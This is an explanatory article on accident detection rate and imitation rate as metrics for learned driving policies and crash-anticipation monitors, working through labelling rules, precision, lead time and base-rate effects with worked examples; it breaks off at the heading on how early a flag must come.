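# Accident Detection Rate and Imitation Rate as Safety Metrics for Learned Driving Policies

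## What the two metrics count

Accident detection rate and imitation rate are scores for software that drives a car or monitors the driving. Accident detection rate is the percentage of accident-prone situations in a test that the software correctly flags. Imitation rate is the percentage of an expert driver's actions that the software reproduces. Developers can compute both from recordings, without a road test. A higher score looks safer on either metric, but neither includes a count of crashes.

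### Policies, logs and tests

A learned driving policy is a model trained on data to map what a vehicle senses to a driving action or a planned path. The vehicle it drives is called the ego vehicle. Conventional self-driving systems divide the job among separate modules for perception, localisation, planning and control. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen et al., 2020) contrasts these with end-to-end systems, in which a neural network makes the main driving decisions. Such a network may take in camera images, the vehicle's current speed and a navigation command such as "turn left", and it outputs either steering and speed commands or a series of waypoints for the vehicle to follow. Newer designs add large vision and language models, but *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) reports that they still rely largely on imitating recorded driving,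 as the early ones did.

The recording is an expert log. For each moment it holds what the sensors picked up and what a human or reference driver did, so *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (2021) treats a log as a sequence of state-action pairs. Training by imitation is ordinary supervised learning on those pairs. The network receives a recorded observation $o_i$ and produces an output, the training procedure compares this output with the expert's action or path $y_i$, and it then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to shrink the average discrepancy over all $N$ pairs:

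$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $L$ is a loss, such as the squared difference between two steering angles. Yang and colleagues treat this as the first of two stages. In the second, post-training, developers refine the policy with other signals, such as rewards for avoiding collisions.

The expert can be a program instead of a person. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, recorded 80 hours of an automated driver in CARLA, a driving simulator. That driver had the exact map and the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, and it kept to 35 km/h on straight roads. A model that matched it at every moment would have copied a program with information that no human driver has.

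In an open-loop test, the tester feeds the policy recorded data and notes the action it outputs at each moment. The action does not affect the next image, which comes from the expert's driving. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives, on a road or in a simulator, and its actions affect what it senses next. Some tests fall between the two. *CCIL* (2023) uses a log-replay simulator, in which the ego vehicle follows the policy's plan for 25 seconds while all other road users repeat their recorded paths, so a car behind will not brake if the ego vehicle slows down more than the original driver did.

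### Accident detection rate

Computing an accident detection rate requires a set of labelled driving situations. An accident-prone situation is a stretch of driving that a stated rule labels as leading, or likely to lead, to a crash, and all other situations in the test count as safe. The nearest standard term is "safety-critical event", from *Naturalistic driving studies*, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes for researchers who code driving video by hand. The term covers crashes, road departures, evasive manoeuvres and several classes of conflict, but the vocabulary does not prescribe an algorithm for detecting them.

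Once the situations are labeled, each falls into one of four cells. The counts below are hypothetical and assume a monitor that processes 1,000 situations, 50 of them accident-prone.

| | Accident-prone | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 (correct flags) | 95 (false alarms) |
| Not flagged | 5 (misses) | 855 (correctly left alone) |
| Total | 50 | 950 |

Three rates follow from the table:

- Accident detection rate, the correct flags divided by all accident-prone situations: 45 / 50 = 90%.
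- False-alarm rate, the false alarms divided by all safe situations: 95 / 950 = 10%.
- Precision, the correct flags divided by all flags: 45 / 140 = 32%.

So a monitor that catches nine in ten dangerous situations can still be wrong in two out of three of its flags. The detection rate alone is also easy to inflate, since a monitor that flags everything scores 100%. Overall accuracy doesn't fix this, because the first monitor is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, while one that never flagged anything would be right in 950.

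Precision also depends on what proportion of accident-prone situations the tester includes. If only 5 situations in 1,000 were accident-prone, which is still more than in ordinary traffic, the monitor's precision would be roughly 4% at the same detection and false-alarm rates. It would raise about 4.5 correct flags for every 99.5 false ones.

The definition doesn't specify what raises the flag, which determines whether a flag can prevent anything. The policy itself may have an output for danger. Tampuu and colleagues describe a model that sets a "hazard stop" label when an obstacle is in a fixed zone ahead, at which point the vehicle should stop. Alternatively, a separate monitor may run alongside the policy during the drive. SafeDAgger, a method for training driving policies, includes such a monitor, which estimates from moment to moment whether the policy needs an expert's help. *Query-Efficient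 Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016) evaluates each trained policy on the test tracks under both a "naive" and a "safe" strategy and reports the damage per lap.

A classifier may also review the recordings after the drive. *TreeIRL* (2025) does this for harsh braking in its road tests, using a classifier trained on human annotations. Such a classifier can help developers find the few bad minutes in a long log, but it cannot affect the drive. Only the policy's own output or a live monitor can do that, and only if something acts on the flag in time. A detection rate of 90% could come from any of these arrangements, so the figure means little unless its publisher states what raised the flags.

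### Imitation rate

Imitation rate is the number of test moments at which the policy's action matches the expert's within a stated tolerance, divided by all test moments. For a set $V$ of recorded moments, with expert action $a_i$, policy action $\hat a_i$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{imitation rate} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i \in V} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|\hat a_i - a_i| \le \varepsilon\,\big]$$

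The bracket equals one where the actions match and zero otherwise. The tolerance used to decide a match can change the result a great deal. For example, if one hour of driving is sampled ten times a second and the policy matches the expert at 34,200 of the 36,000 moments, the imitation rate is 95%. The other 1,800 moments add up to three minutes of driving. The rate is the same whether those three minutes are scattered along a straight road or concentrated at junctions.

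Accident detection rate is calculated only over accident-prone situations, so a long uneventful drive adds nothing to its denominator. Imitation rate is calculated over every moment, and Tampuu and colleagues note that common behaviour, such as driving straight at a steady speed, dominates the datasets. A policy could therefore reach a high imitation rate on a test with hardly any moments in which a crash was near. The metrics also differ in what they treat as correct: accident detection rate depends on a labelling rule for what counts as danger, whereas imitation rate takes the expert's choice as right by definition, even when the expert drove badly.

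### Two names without a standard definition

Neither name has a standard definition, and no published paper appears to define the two as a pair. Measures with other names serve the same purposes.

Detection rate is the better established of the two metrics. Engineers have built automatic detectors for highway incidents since the 1970s, and Sun, Mallick and colleagues (2021), in *A data-centric weak supervised learning for highway traffic incident detection*, define detection rate as correctly detected incidents divided by all incidents. Accident detection rate is the same ratio with a different event. Sun and colleagues' default model, which used data from sensors in the pavement of a Californian highway, raised 231 alarms on a test with 211 incidents. It was correct in 203 of those alarms, so its detection rate was 203 / 211 = 96%. They also note that the formula varies across the literature.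 One earlier paper seems to include all detections in the numerator, right or wrong, which would give their own model a rate of 109%.

Definitions of the false-alarm rate vary even more. Sun and colleagues divide false alarms by all alarms, which is one minus precision. *Real-Time Accident Detection in Traffic Surveillance Using Deep Learning* (Ghahremannezhad, Shi and Liu, 2022) divides them by the number of real conflicts. For the 95 false alarms in the table above, these two formulas give 68% and 190%, while dividing by safe situations gives 10%. Sun and colleagues object to dividing by safe situations because normal traffic is so plentiful that the rate will nearly always look low. That is a fair warning against reading the rate alone. However, the rate does not change when a tester adds more dangerous cases, and precision can be reported alongside it to show the burden of false alarms.

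Counts help readers check the percentages. For a second model, Sun and colleagues report 168 correct detections and a detection rate of 0.90, but 168 out of 211 is 0.80, so either the denominator changed or one of the figures is wrong. Ghahremannezhad and colleagues compare their false-alarm rate of 6.89% (two false alarms over 29 conflicts) with 0.53% for the system in *Computer Vision-based Accident Detection in Traffic Surveillance* (2019), which they list as tested on 45 videos. If each video contained one accident, a single false alarm would give 2.2% under their formula, so the two percentages probably measure different things.

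A larger difference between these systems and a driving policy is timing. Road sensors and surveillance cameras mostly detect an accident during or after it, so that traffic managers can redirect vehicles or send an ambulance. *Towards Vision Zero* (2025) reports 96.67% precision for a rule-based detector on a motorway, which is a good result for that purpose, but the detection comes too late to prevent the crash. The title of a survey, *Vision-Based Traffic Accident Detection and Anticipation* (2023), lists detection and anticipation as separate tasks. Anticipation means predicting the crash from video before it occurs, and it is the relevant task for a vehicle that still has time to react. Research on anticipation usually calls the share of dangerous cases caught recall, and *TAD* (2022) uses the same word for detection in surveillance footage. Recall in anticipation is the closest published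 equivalent of accident detection rate, but it also requires the flag to come some time before the crash.

Action accuracy is the closest equivalent on the imitation side. Codevilla and colleagues sort steering angles into left, straight and right and count how often the model's class differs from the expert's. They also count how often the model's error exceeds a set fraction of the expert's steering angle. Subtracting either error rate from one gives an imitation rate.

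More often, researchers report a distance. Displacement error is the distance between the policy's planned path and the expert's recorded one. Turning it into an imitation rate requires setting a limit in metres and counting the moments that fall within it. *CCIL* averages the distance between the path the ego vehicle drove in simulation and the human driver's path. *IGDrivSim* (2024) measures deviation from the expert as "log divergence" and reports it next to the rates of collision and of leaving the road. Both of these measures come from runs in which the policy was driving, so they are closed-loop, although they resemble an open-loop score. *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver* (2024), a study of simulated racing drivers, explicitly distinguishes the two kinds of measure. It defines "open-loop policy similarity" as the likelihood that the policy produces the expert's actions along the expert's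 recorded path, and notes that this similarity is typically not enough to make the driven paths similar. Imitation rate, as defined above, is an open-loop measure.

### Why developers want such scores

Crashes are too rare to guide daily development. Tampuu and colleagues estimate that proving a fleet of reasonable size has few enough accidents would take millions of hours of driving, and a team that changes its model every week cannot wait for that. *TreeIRL* notes that the number of collisions in road tests will always be zero because the safety driver takes over first, so its road results are substitutes such as miles per safety takeover. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) tests crash rate separately in simulation, where an unbiased estimate requires the modelled traffic to match real traffic both in everyday behaviour and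 in how often safety-critical events occur.

Recorded data avoid most of this. Testing on a log puts nobody at risk, and a team can run every new version of a policy against the same log. Data are also plentiful, at least for normal driving. *Imitation Is Not Enough* draws on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in cities.

Recordings of dangerous events are much scarcer. The rarity of these events makes crash rates slow to measure, and it also keeps test sets small. Ghahremannezhad and colleagues report a detection rate of 93.1%, which is 27 conflicts out of 29. Each conflict changes the rate by more than three percentage points, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 98%, even assuming that clips collected from YouTube resemble the conflicts a camera would record at an ordinary junction.

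Both scores are therefore proxies for how often the vehicle will crash, which is slow, expensive and dangerous to measure directly. How much a high score for a policy or its monitor indicates about crash frequency has to be tested empirically. Codevilla and colleagues tested the link between open-loop error and driving quality in two simulated towns, and *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) re-examined it in a broader set of simulated conditions.

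## When a flagged situation counts as a detection

To compute an accident detection rate, a tester has to decide whether each situation was dangerous and whether the monitor flagged it. Recordings don't mark which seconds are dangerous, and most monitors output a risk score that changes many times a second rather than a yes or no. The tester therefore has to choose when the danger starts, how high the score must rise to count as a flag, how early the flag must come, and whether to count moments or whole crashes. These choices alone can change the detection rate for one monitor on one recording from 0% to 100%.

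### One crash scored several ways

Consider an invented recording of the six seconds before a crash. At 5.5 seconds before impact the ego vehicle squeezes past a parked van, and nothing comes of it. Later a car edges out of a side road and the ego vehicle hits it. The monitor outputs a risk score between 0 and 1 every half-second:

| Seconds before the crash | 6.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
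|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Suppose the monitor raises a flag whenever the score reaches 0.5. It then flags four moments, one beside the van and three just before the crash. What share of the dangerous moments it caught depends on the labelling rule:

| Which moments count as dangerous | Dangerous | Flagged | Detection rate |
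|---|---|---|---|
| Every moment of a recording that ends in a crash | 12 | 4 | 33% |
| From 3.0 s, when a reviewer who knows the outcome sees the other car's wheels turn | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| From 2.0 s, when a reviewer who does not know the outcome becomes worried | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| From 1.0 s, when no manoeuvre could still prevent the crash | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The threshold matters as much. If the danger still starts at 2.0 seconds, there are eight safe moments and four dangerous ones. At a threshold of 0.35, the monitor catches all four dangerous moments but also flags two of the safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 25%. At 0.5, the detection rate is 75% and the false-alarm rate is 12.5%. At 0.7, the monitor catches half of the dangerous moments and raises no false alarms.

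A tester who counts whole crashes instead of moments would give the monitor 100% at all three thresholds, since it raises at least one flag after the danger begins. The result can change if the tester also requires a minimum lead time between a valid flag and the crash. At a threshold of 0.5, the first valid flag comes 1.5 seconds before impact, so the monitor detects the crash if the minimum is one second but misses it if the minimum is two. A tester who accepts any flag in the recording would count the one raised for the van and credit the monitor with 5.5 seconds of warning.

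### Who decides when the danger began

Researchers have used versions of several of these rules. Developers of early accident-anticipation models used the broadest one for training. They labelled every frame of an accident video 1 and every frame of a safe video 0, and gave less weight to frames far from the crash. In *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction* (2025), Zhao, Zou and colleagues object that risk changes from frame to frame, so a uniform label trains a model to flag danger in frames where there is none yet.

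In their own test, Zhao and colleagues use two collections of dashcam video, CAP (11,727 videos) and DADA (2,000 videos), in which human annotators marked when an anomaly first appeared and when the crash occurred. The average gap between the two marks is 1.86 seconds on CAP and 1.66 seconds on DADA. These marks are rough. Zhao and colleagues discuss four test videos in detail and judge that the annotators marked the onset too early in two and too late in one. An error of half a second is more than a quarter of the average gap in either collection.

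An annotator who works through crash videos also knows how each one ends, and so probably marks the onset earlier, as did the reviewer who knew which car's wheels to watch. An earlier onset lowers a monitor's rate when it is counted by moments, because it adds early, hard-to-spot moments to the denominator, but it also lengthens the period in which a flag can count toward lead time.

Hicsonmez, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation*, also call onset labels subjective, and they note that Nexar, another dashcam dataset, has none. For training, they treat the last two seconds before every crash as dangerous. This rule is consistent, but it marks the same two seconds whether a lorry drifts across the line for four seconds or a child runs out half a second before impact.

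The label can also be computed. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, define a moment as dangerous if a collision was already unavoidable. They determine this after the trip, when the paths of all the other vehicles are known. For each moment, an optimisation program searches for any sequence of braking, accelerating and steering, within the limits of tyre grip, that would have kept the ego vehicle clear of the others for the next two seconds. If there is none, the monitor should have raised a flag by then.

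This method needs no annotator's opinion, but it assumes that the other drivers would have done the same thing whatever the ego vehicle did. A larger drawback is that it treats near misses as safe. Yan and colleagues exclude near misses because they are hard to define objectively, and count any flag on a trip without a crash as a false alarm. If a van swerved at the ego vehicle and narrowly missed it, flagging the van would be a false alarm.

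### Average precision and mean time-to-accident

Most research on accident anticipation uses short dashcam clips, some of which end in a crash. Three widely used collections are the Dashcam Accident Dataset (DAD), the Car Crash Dataset (CCD) and AnAn Accident Detection (A3D). In *ROAR*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2025) test a model on all three. They score each clip as a whole, treating it as flagged if the predicted probability of an accident crosses the threshold in at least one frame.

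Researchers usually summarise such results with two numbers, which Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan (2026), in *VAGNet*, define in the standard way. Average precision avoids the choice of a single threshold. The tester starts with a threshold so high that hardly anything crosses it and lowers it step by step. At each step the model catches more of the accident clips, so recall $R$ rises, and it usually flags more normal clips too, so precision $P$ tends to fall. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve:

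$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 P(R)\,dR$$

A perfect model scores 100%. A model that rated clips at random would score roughly the share of accident clips in the test, which varies a great deal between datasets. DAD has 620 accident clips and 1,130 normal ones, so a random model would score about 35%. Liu and colleagues report that accidents make up more than 90% of the data in A3D, so a random model would score more than 90% there. They warn that models trained on such data learn to predict an accident almost every time.

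Time-to-accident measures how early the flag comes. If the crash begins at time $\tau$ and $a_t$ is the risk score at time $t$, then for a threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{TTA}(\theta) = \tau - \min\{\,t \le \tau : a_t \ge \theta\,\}$$

Time-to-accident is the time between the first frame that crossed the threshold and the crash. Mean time-to-accident averages this over clips and over many thresholds. On the invented curve above, thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 give 6.0, 5.5 and 1.0 seconds, a mean of 4.2 seconds. Yet the side-road car showed no sign of trouble earlier than 3.0 seconds before impact.

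The formula can reward indiscriminate flagging because it counts the first threshold crossing, whatever its cause, and uses only clips that end in a crash. A model that flags every frame of every video therefore gets the longest lead time the clips allow, and its false alarms on normal clips don't lower its score. Averaging over thresholds makes this problem worse, because nearly any model will flag almost every frame at a very low threshold.

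In published results on DAD, average precision and mean lead time don't always rise together. In the table that Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan compile, the 2017 model that came with the dataset has an average precision of 48.1% and a mean lead time of 1.34 seconds. Of two models from 2024, DAA-GNN has the higher precision, at 75.2% with 1.47 seconds, and Graph(Graph) has the longer lead time, at 63.6% with 4.45 seconds. Their own model, VAGNet, has 78.0% and 4.41 seconds. These figures don't show how much of a four-second lead is foresight.

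On DADA, VAGNet's mean lead time is 3.09 seconds, measured on five-second clips with the crash in the last two seconds. Human annotators of DADA saw the first sign of trouble only 1.66 seconds before the crash on average. The comparison is rough because the two papers selected their clips differently. But unless the network detects cues that people miss, much of the 3.09 seconds must come from scores that were high before anything had gone wrong.

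The normal clips can also distort the results. Most of CCD's crash videos are low-quality YouTube clips, while its normal driving videos come from a separate high-quality collection. Many models score above 99% average precision on CCD, and Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan think this likely reflects the difference in video quality rather than an ability to anticipate accidents. They leave CCD out. For DADA and DoTA, which consist entirely of accident videos, they take the normal clips from the uneventful early parts of those videos, so that a model can't pass the test by recognising poor video quality.

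### Scoring only at tolerable false-alarm rates

Zhao and colleagues change both the model and the scoring. Their model, TOP, takes half a second of video and outputs twenty scores, one for each tenth of a second over the next two seconds. Each score estimates the chance that a crash happens at exactly that time, and the system raises an alert if any score crosses the threshold. In training, only the score for the actual crash time is labeled 1. Annotators can mark the time of impact precisely but not the onset, so the approach relies on the time of impact.

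Zhao and colleagues cap the false-alarm rate at $\lambda$, 10% by default, and ignore results above it. They then average recall over all false-alarm rates from zero to the cap, separately for video from about 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 seconds before the crash. (The formula they print could never exceed $\lambda$, so they evidently divide the result by $\lambda$.) They also use a stricter rule for lead time, which an alarm earns only if it comes after the annotated onset. Earlier alarms count as false, and a missed crash counts as zero seconds. Under this rule, no model can average more than 1.86 seconds on CAP. On the invented curve, with the onset at 2.0 seconds, the mean lead time over the same three thresholds falls from 4.2 seconds to 1.5.

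The effect on TOP's own results for CAP is large:

| Cap on false-alarm rate | Recall at 0.5 s | Recall at 1.0 s | Recall at 1.5 s | Mean recall | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no cap) | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 1.59 s |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.86 s |
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.44 s |

Part of this drop comes from a change of scale, because a model that flagged at random would average 0.5 without a cap, 0.05 at a cap of 10% and 0.005 at 1%. TOP does far better than chance in every row. Still, with false alarms capped at 1%, it catches only about a third of crashes half a second ahead and almost none a second and a half ahead.

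Under the 10% cap, TOP reaches a mean recall of 0.43 on CAP and 0.33 on DADA, compared with 0.30 and 0.24 for GSC, the best earlier model Zhao and colleagues tested. One older model scores 0.036 on CAP, slightly worse than random flagging. Zhao and colleagues argue that the lead times of over three seconds in some earlier papers came from counting false alarms as early warnings.

Even the default cap is generous. The paper gives more than one false alarm per minute as an example of an unacceptable rate, and it measures recall against half-second segments of safe driving, 120 per minute. If each flagged segment triggered its own alarm, a false-alarm rate of 10% would mean twelve false alarms a minute, and 1% would mean slightly more than one. By that standard, only the bottom row of the table comes close to a usable system, though the count would be lower if consecutive flagged segments triggered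 a single alarm.

Treating every alarm before the onset as false probably also rejects some good alarms, because the onset marks are inconsistent. A careful driver slows when a ball rolls into the road, before any child appears. If the annotator marked the onset when the child appeared, a monitor that reacted to the ball would lose credit. But the older rule, which accepts every alarm, is clearly worse, since a monitor can satisfy it without using any information about the road.

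### The separation score

Hicsonmez and colleagues criticize capped recall for using only a few short stretches of the risk curve. The safe examples come from just before the onset, and the dangerous ones come from the last two seconds before the crash. They sketch three curves with nearly the same recall score and the same lead time. One produces false alarms early in the video, and another barely rises as the crash approaches. Only the third, which stays low and then climbs steadily, would make a good warning system.

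Their separation score uses the whole curve. It takes the average risk score before the onset, $s_{\text{pre}}$, and the average from the onset to the crash, $s_{\text{post}}$, and combines them:

$$s = \frac{1 - s_{\text{pre}} + s_{\text{post}}}{2}$$

A model scores 1 if it outputs zero risk before the onset and full risk afterward. It scores 0.5 if it always outputs full risk or always outputs zero risk, which closes the loophole in mean time-to-accident.

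PRE-ACT, the model in the same paper, learns a target that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 over the last two seconds before a crash. Compared with a version trained only to tell dangerous clips from safe ones, it raises the separation score from 0.694 to 0.724 on CAP and from 0.696 to 0.740 on DADA. On CAP the whole gain comes from lower predicted risk before the onset, where the average falls from 0.420 to 0.344. The average after the onset also falls slightly. Hicsonmez and colleagues could compare PRE-ACT only with their own baseline, because the trained versions of other groups' models are not public.

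A gain of 0.03 in the separation score is hard to interpret. The invented curve has a separation score of 0.68, which rises to 0.71 if its one false alarm is removed by lowering the score beside the van from 0.6 to 0.2. The separation score also depends on how a model spreads its numbers. If the monitor rounded every score to 0 or 1 at the threshold of 0.5, it would raise the same flags, but its separation score would rise to 0.81. The measure is therefore useful for comparing versions of one model that use the same scale, but much less useful for ranking models from different developers. It also needs the onset label that the measure's inventors call subjective.

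PRE-ACT improves on TOP's published figures on the capped measures. Its mean recall is 0.48 against TOP's 0.43 on CAP, and 0.44 against 0.33 on DADA. Its mean lead time on CAP is 1.13 seconds, against 0.86 for TOP. Most of the gain comes close to the crash, and at 1.5 seconds ahead PRE-ACT is slightly behind TOP on CAP (0.20 against 0.21).

### SelfOracle, a monitor for a driving policy

Dashcam models analyze road footage, usually from cars driven by humans. SelfOracle, an early monitor built for learned driving policies, checks whether a policy's input is unlike its training data. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) built it from an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to redraw it. An autoencoder trained only on normal driving redraws familiar scenes well but unfamiliar ones badly, so the error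 can serve as a warning signal.

SelfOracle computes the average squared difference between each camera image and its reconstruction, then smooths this error over several frames so that one odd image does not set off an alarm. Before the drive, it fits a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution over positive numbers, to the errors from normal driving. The developer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$, and the threshold is the error that normal driving would exceed with probability $\varepsilon$. The method needs no examples of crashes and no access to the policy's internals.

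For the test, Stocco and colleagues trained three steering networks to drive several laps in clear conditions without a failure, meaning a collision or a departure from the road. They then ran each network on three simulated tracks under eight conditions: normal, four single changes (a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog), and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. This gave 72 simulations of two laps each.

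SelfOracle's labelling rule differs sharply from the dashcam ones. A dangerous window lasts about three seconds and ends more than four seconds before the failure, to leave time for a response. An alarm inside the window is a correct detection, and alarms during the final four seconds do not count. On the invented curve, SelfOracle's rule would count the flag beside the parked van, 5.5 seconds before the crash, but not the three flags that concerned the crash itself. Zhao and colleagues' rule would do the reverse, so detection rates under the two rules cannot be compared.

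The abstract and introduction give the headline result: SelfOracle anticipates 77% of failures up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. The detailed results do not support that combination. The best-known variant, which uses a variational autoencoder, did these things at its two settings:

| Target false-alarm rate | Dangerous windows caught | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, altered conditions | Precision, altered conditions |
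|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 405 of 526 (77%) | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 294 of 526 (56%) | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The 77% figure comes from the looser setting, where the false alarm rate in normal conditions was nearly five times the stated 1%. No other variant reached 77% at either setting. The six-second figure also needs a qualification. Performance hardly declined as Stocco and colleagues moved the window further from the failure, and they suspect this was partly because the simulated weather worsened gradually by design. Heavy rain six seconds before a failure shows that conditions are bad, but a monitor cannot infer from it that a crash is six seconds away.

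The same experiment shows how much the results depend on the threshold. A variant that predicts each image from the preceding ones had the highest area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds (0.329, against 0.320 for the variational autoencoder). But at the 5% setting, the threshold it would actually have used, it caught only 10% of the dangerous windows, with practically no false alarms.

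Later warning models have a harder task, because they must pick out a particular crash in real traffic. With false alarms capped at 1% on CAP, PRE-ACT (2026) has an average recall of 0.50 at half a second before the crash, 0.11 at one second and 0.03 at 1.5 seconds. These figures are not comparable with SelfOracle's 56%, for the reasons above, but they suggest that models still cannot predict ordinary crashes from video several seconds ahead with few false alarms.

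### Rules that compute danger from motion

A monitor can calculate danger without learning from video if it has the positions and speeds of other road users and an assumption about what they will do next. Yan and colleagues compare three measures of danger calculated this way.

Time-to-collision assumes that every vehicle keeps its current speed and heading. It divides the gap to the vehicle ahead by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a 20-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives two seconds. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric (PCM) makes the same assumption about the other vehicles, but lets the ego vehicle take evasive action and measures how hard it would have to brake or swerve. The Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric (MPrISM) assumes that another driver does whatever is most likely to cause a collision and that the ego vehicle makes the best possible response.

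Yan and colleagues tested these measures on 5,050 simulated trips, 50 of which ended in a crash. In each trip, a learned driving policy controlled the ego vehicle for 400 metres along a three-lane highway. They used the "collision unavoidable" label and varied each measure's threshold. In a separate analysis of individual cases, they fixed the thresholds at one second for time-to-collision and MPrISM, and at a required acceleration of 8 metres per second squared for PCM.

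MPrISM had the highest recall. According to the abstract, PCM had the "best accuracy", but the curves behind that statement concern precision, on which PCM and time-to-collision were about equal. PCM detected more of the danger than time-to-collision did. No measure was best on both recall and precision, and individual cases show why. MPrISM assumes bad behaviour, so it catches drivers who behave badly but also flags many who do not. In one case, the ego vehicle overtakes a car in the next lane without incident, but MPrISM raises a false alarm because it assumes the car will swerve across. In another, a car cuts in sharply and a crash follows. MPrISM detects the danger, PCM misses it because it predicts that the car will hold its course, and time-to-collision ignores the car because it is not yet in the same lane.

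All three measures missed a collision between two vehicles that moved into the same lane. MPrISM predicted overlapping paths, but it represents each vehicle as a single circle, and the circles did not touch. With larger circles, MPrISM would have detected this crash but raised more false alarms elsewhere.

When Yan and colleagues required a flag half a second or a full second before the collision became unavoidable, the area under the curve of recall against false alarms fell for all three measures. In a recorded crash at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, MPrISM flagged the crash 0.7 seconds before that point and PCM 0.5 seconds before. Time-to-collision missed it because the other car was never ahead in the same lane.

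They recommend MPrISM as a live safeguard for a driving system, where missing a danger does the most harm, and PCM for assessing a vehicle's safety on the road, where false alarms would distort the result. The advice is reasonable, but it is based on crashes from a single type of simulated highway. In *Safety Metrics Assessment Using Logged Vehicle Trajectory Data*, a shorter account of the work, Yan, Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed perfect perception. A real vehicle has to estimate positions and speeds, and a sudden error in an estimate can set off an alarm or suppress one.

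### Why rare danger makes most flags false

All these tests contain far more danger than a road does. In Yan and colleagues' simulation the ego vehicle crashes about once every 40 kilometres. In SelfOracle's altered conditions, about 6% of the windows were dangerous. As in the earlier example of 1,000 situations, precision falls as danger becomes rarer. If a share $p$ of windows is dangerous, and the monitor has detection rate $d$ and false-alarm rate $f$, then:

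$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Take SelfOracle's headline figures of 77% and 1%, and assume that one window in 10,000 is dangerous. In 10,000 windows the monitor raises on average 0.77 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so roughly 0.8% of its flags are correct. On a test set that is half dangerous, the same monitor would be right in about 99% of its flags. The measured settings give a similar picture:

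| Detection rate and false-alarm rate | Precision if half of windows are dangerous | Precision if 1 in 10,000 is (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 77% and 1% (headline) | 98.7% | 0.8% |
| 77% and 4.6% (looser setting) | 94% | 0.2% |
| 56% and 0.2% (stricter setting) | 99.6% | 2.7% |

The stricter setting is only slightly better than the headline setting on the balanced test, but it is more than three times as precise under the assumed road conditions. Ten thousand three-second windows cover a little over eight hours of driving, and ordinary drivers crash much less often than those conditions assume, so the true precision of a crash warning would be even lower.

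In the headline case, the monitor sounds a false alarm every five minutes. That is well within the limit of one a minute mentioned above, yet a driver would hear about 130 false alarms for every correct one. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 13,000 windows, or one in nearly eleven hours. Verifying such a rate takes at least hundreds of hours of uneventful driving, which a collection of short clips does not supply.

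Yan and colleagues point out that a curve of recall against false-alarm rate is robust to a biased test set but can hide many false alarms. A precision-recall curve shows them, provided the test set contains a realistic share of dangerous situations.

### What accident clips leave out

Accident clips cannot give a trustworthy precision or false-alarm rate for everyday driving. To stop models from exploiting differences between cameras, researchers take the safe examples from the same videos as the crashes, often from the seconds just before the trouble starts. That solves the problem found in CCD, but it produces an unusual sample of safe driving, with few of the school runs, car parks and motorway hours that make up everyday driving. The clips also omit most dangerous situations that ended without a crash. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan show examples in which a close pass and a crash look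 much the same from the dashcam, and a dataset with few close passes will make a model look better at telling the two apart than it is.

Results transfer unevenly even between crash datasets. Hicsonmez and colleagues trained PRE-ACT on CAP and tested it on the other datasets without further training. On DADA, it did slightly better than a model trained on DADA. On Nexar, its mean recall at the 10% cap was 0.36, about 0.15 below the version adapted to Nexar. That drop is more than a quarter of the adapted version's score, though Hicsonmez and colleagues call it slight and attribute it to differences in geography, cameras and traffic.

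A detection rate counts only the dangerous situations that someone collected and labelled, so failing to detect other kinds of danger does not lower it. Most crashes in DAD, for instance, do not involve the vehicle with the camera, so a high score there gives little information about the crashes that a driving policy could prevent. SelfOracle's test varied only light and weather, so its 77% would be the same whether or not it could detect a car running a red light on a clear afternoon. An autoencoder might miss such a car because the scene could closely resemble its training data.

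## From a correct warning to an avoided crash

A flag prevents a crash only if it comes early enough, the policy uses it, a safe action is available, the policy chooses that action, and the vehicle carries it out. If each of these five conditions were met 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones were met, the monitor would prevent 59% of the crashes it flags. Accident detection rate covers only the first condition, and only partly, because a tester's minimum lead time may be shorter than the time the car needs.

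The accident detection rate can also overstate how much a monitor helps, because a correct warning changes nothing if the policy would have braked for the obstacle anyway. To measure the monitor's effect, a tester has to run the policy through the same situations with and without the monitor and compare the number of crashes.

### How early a flag must come

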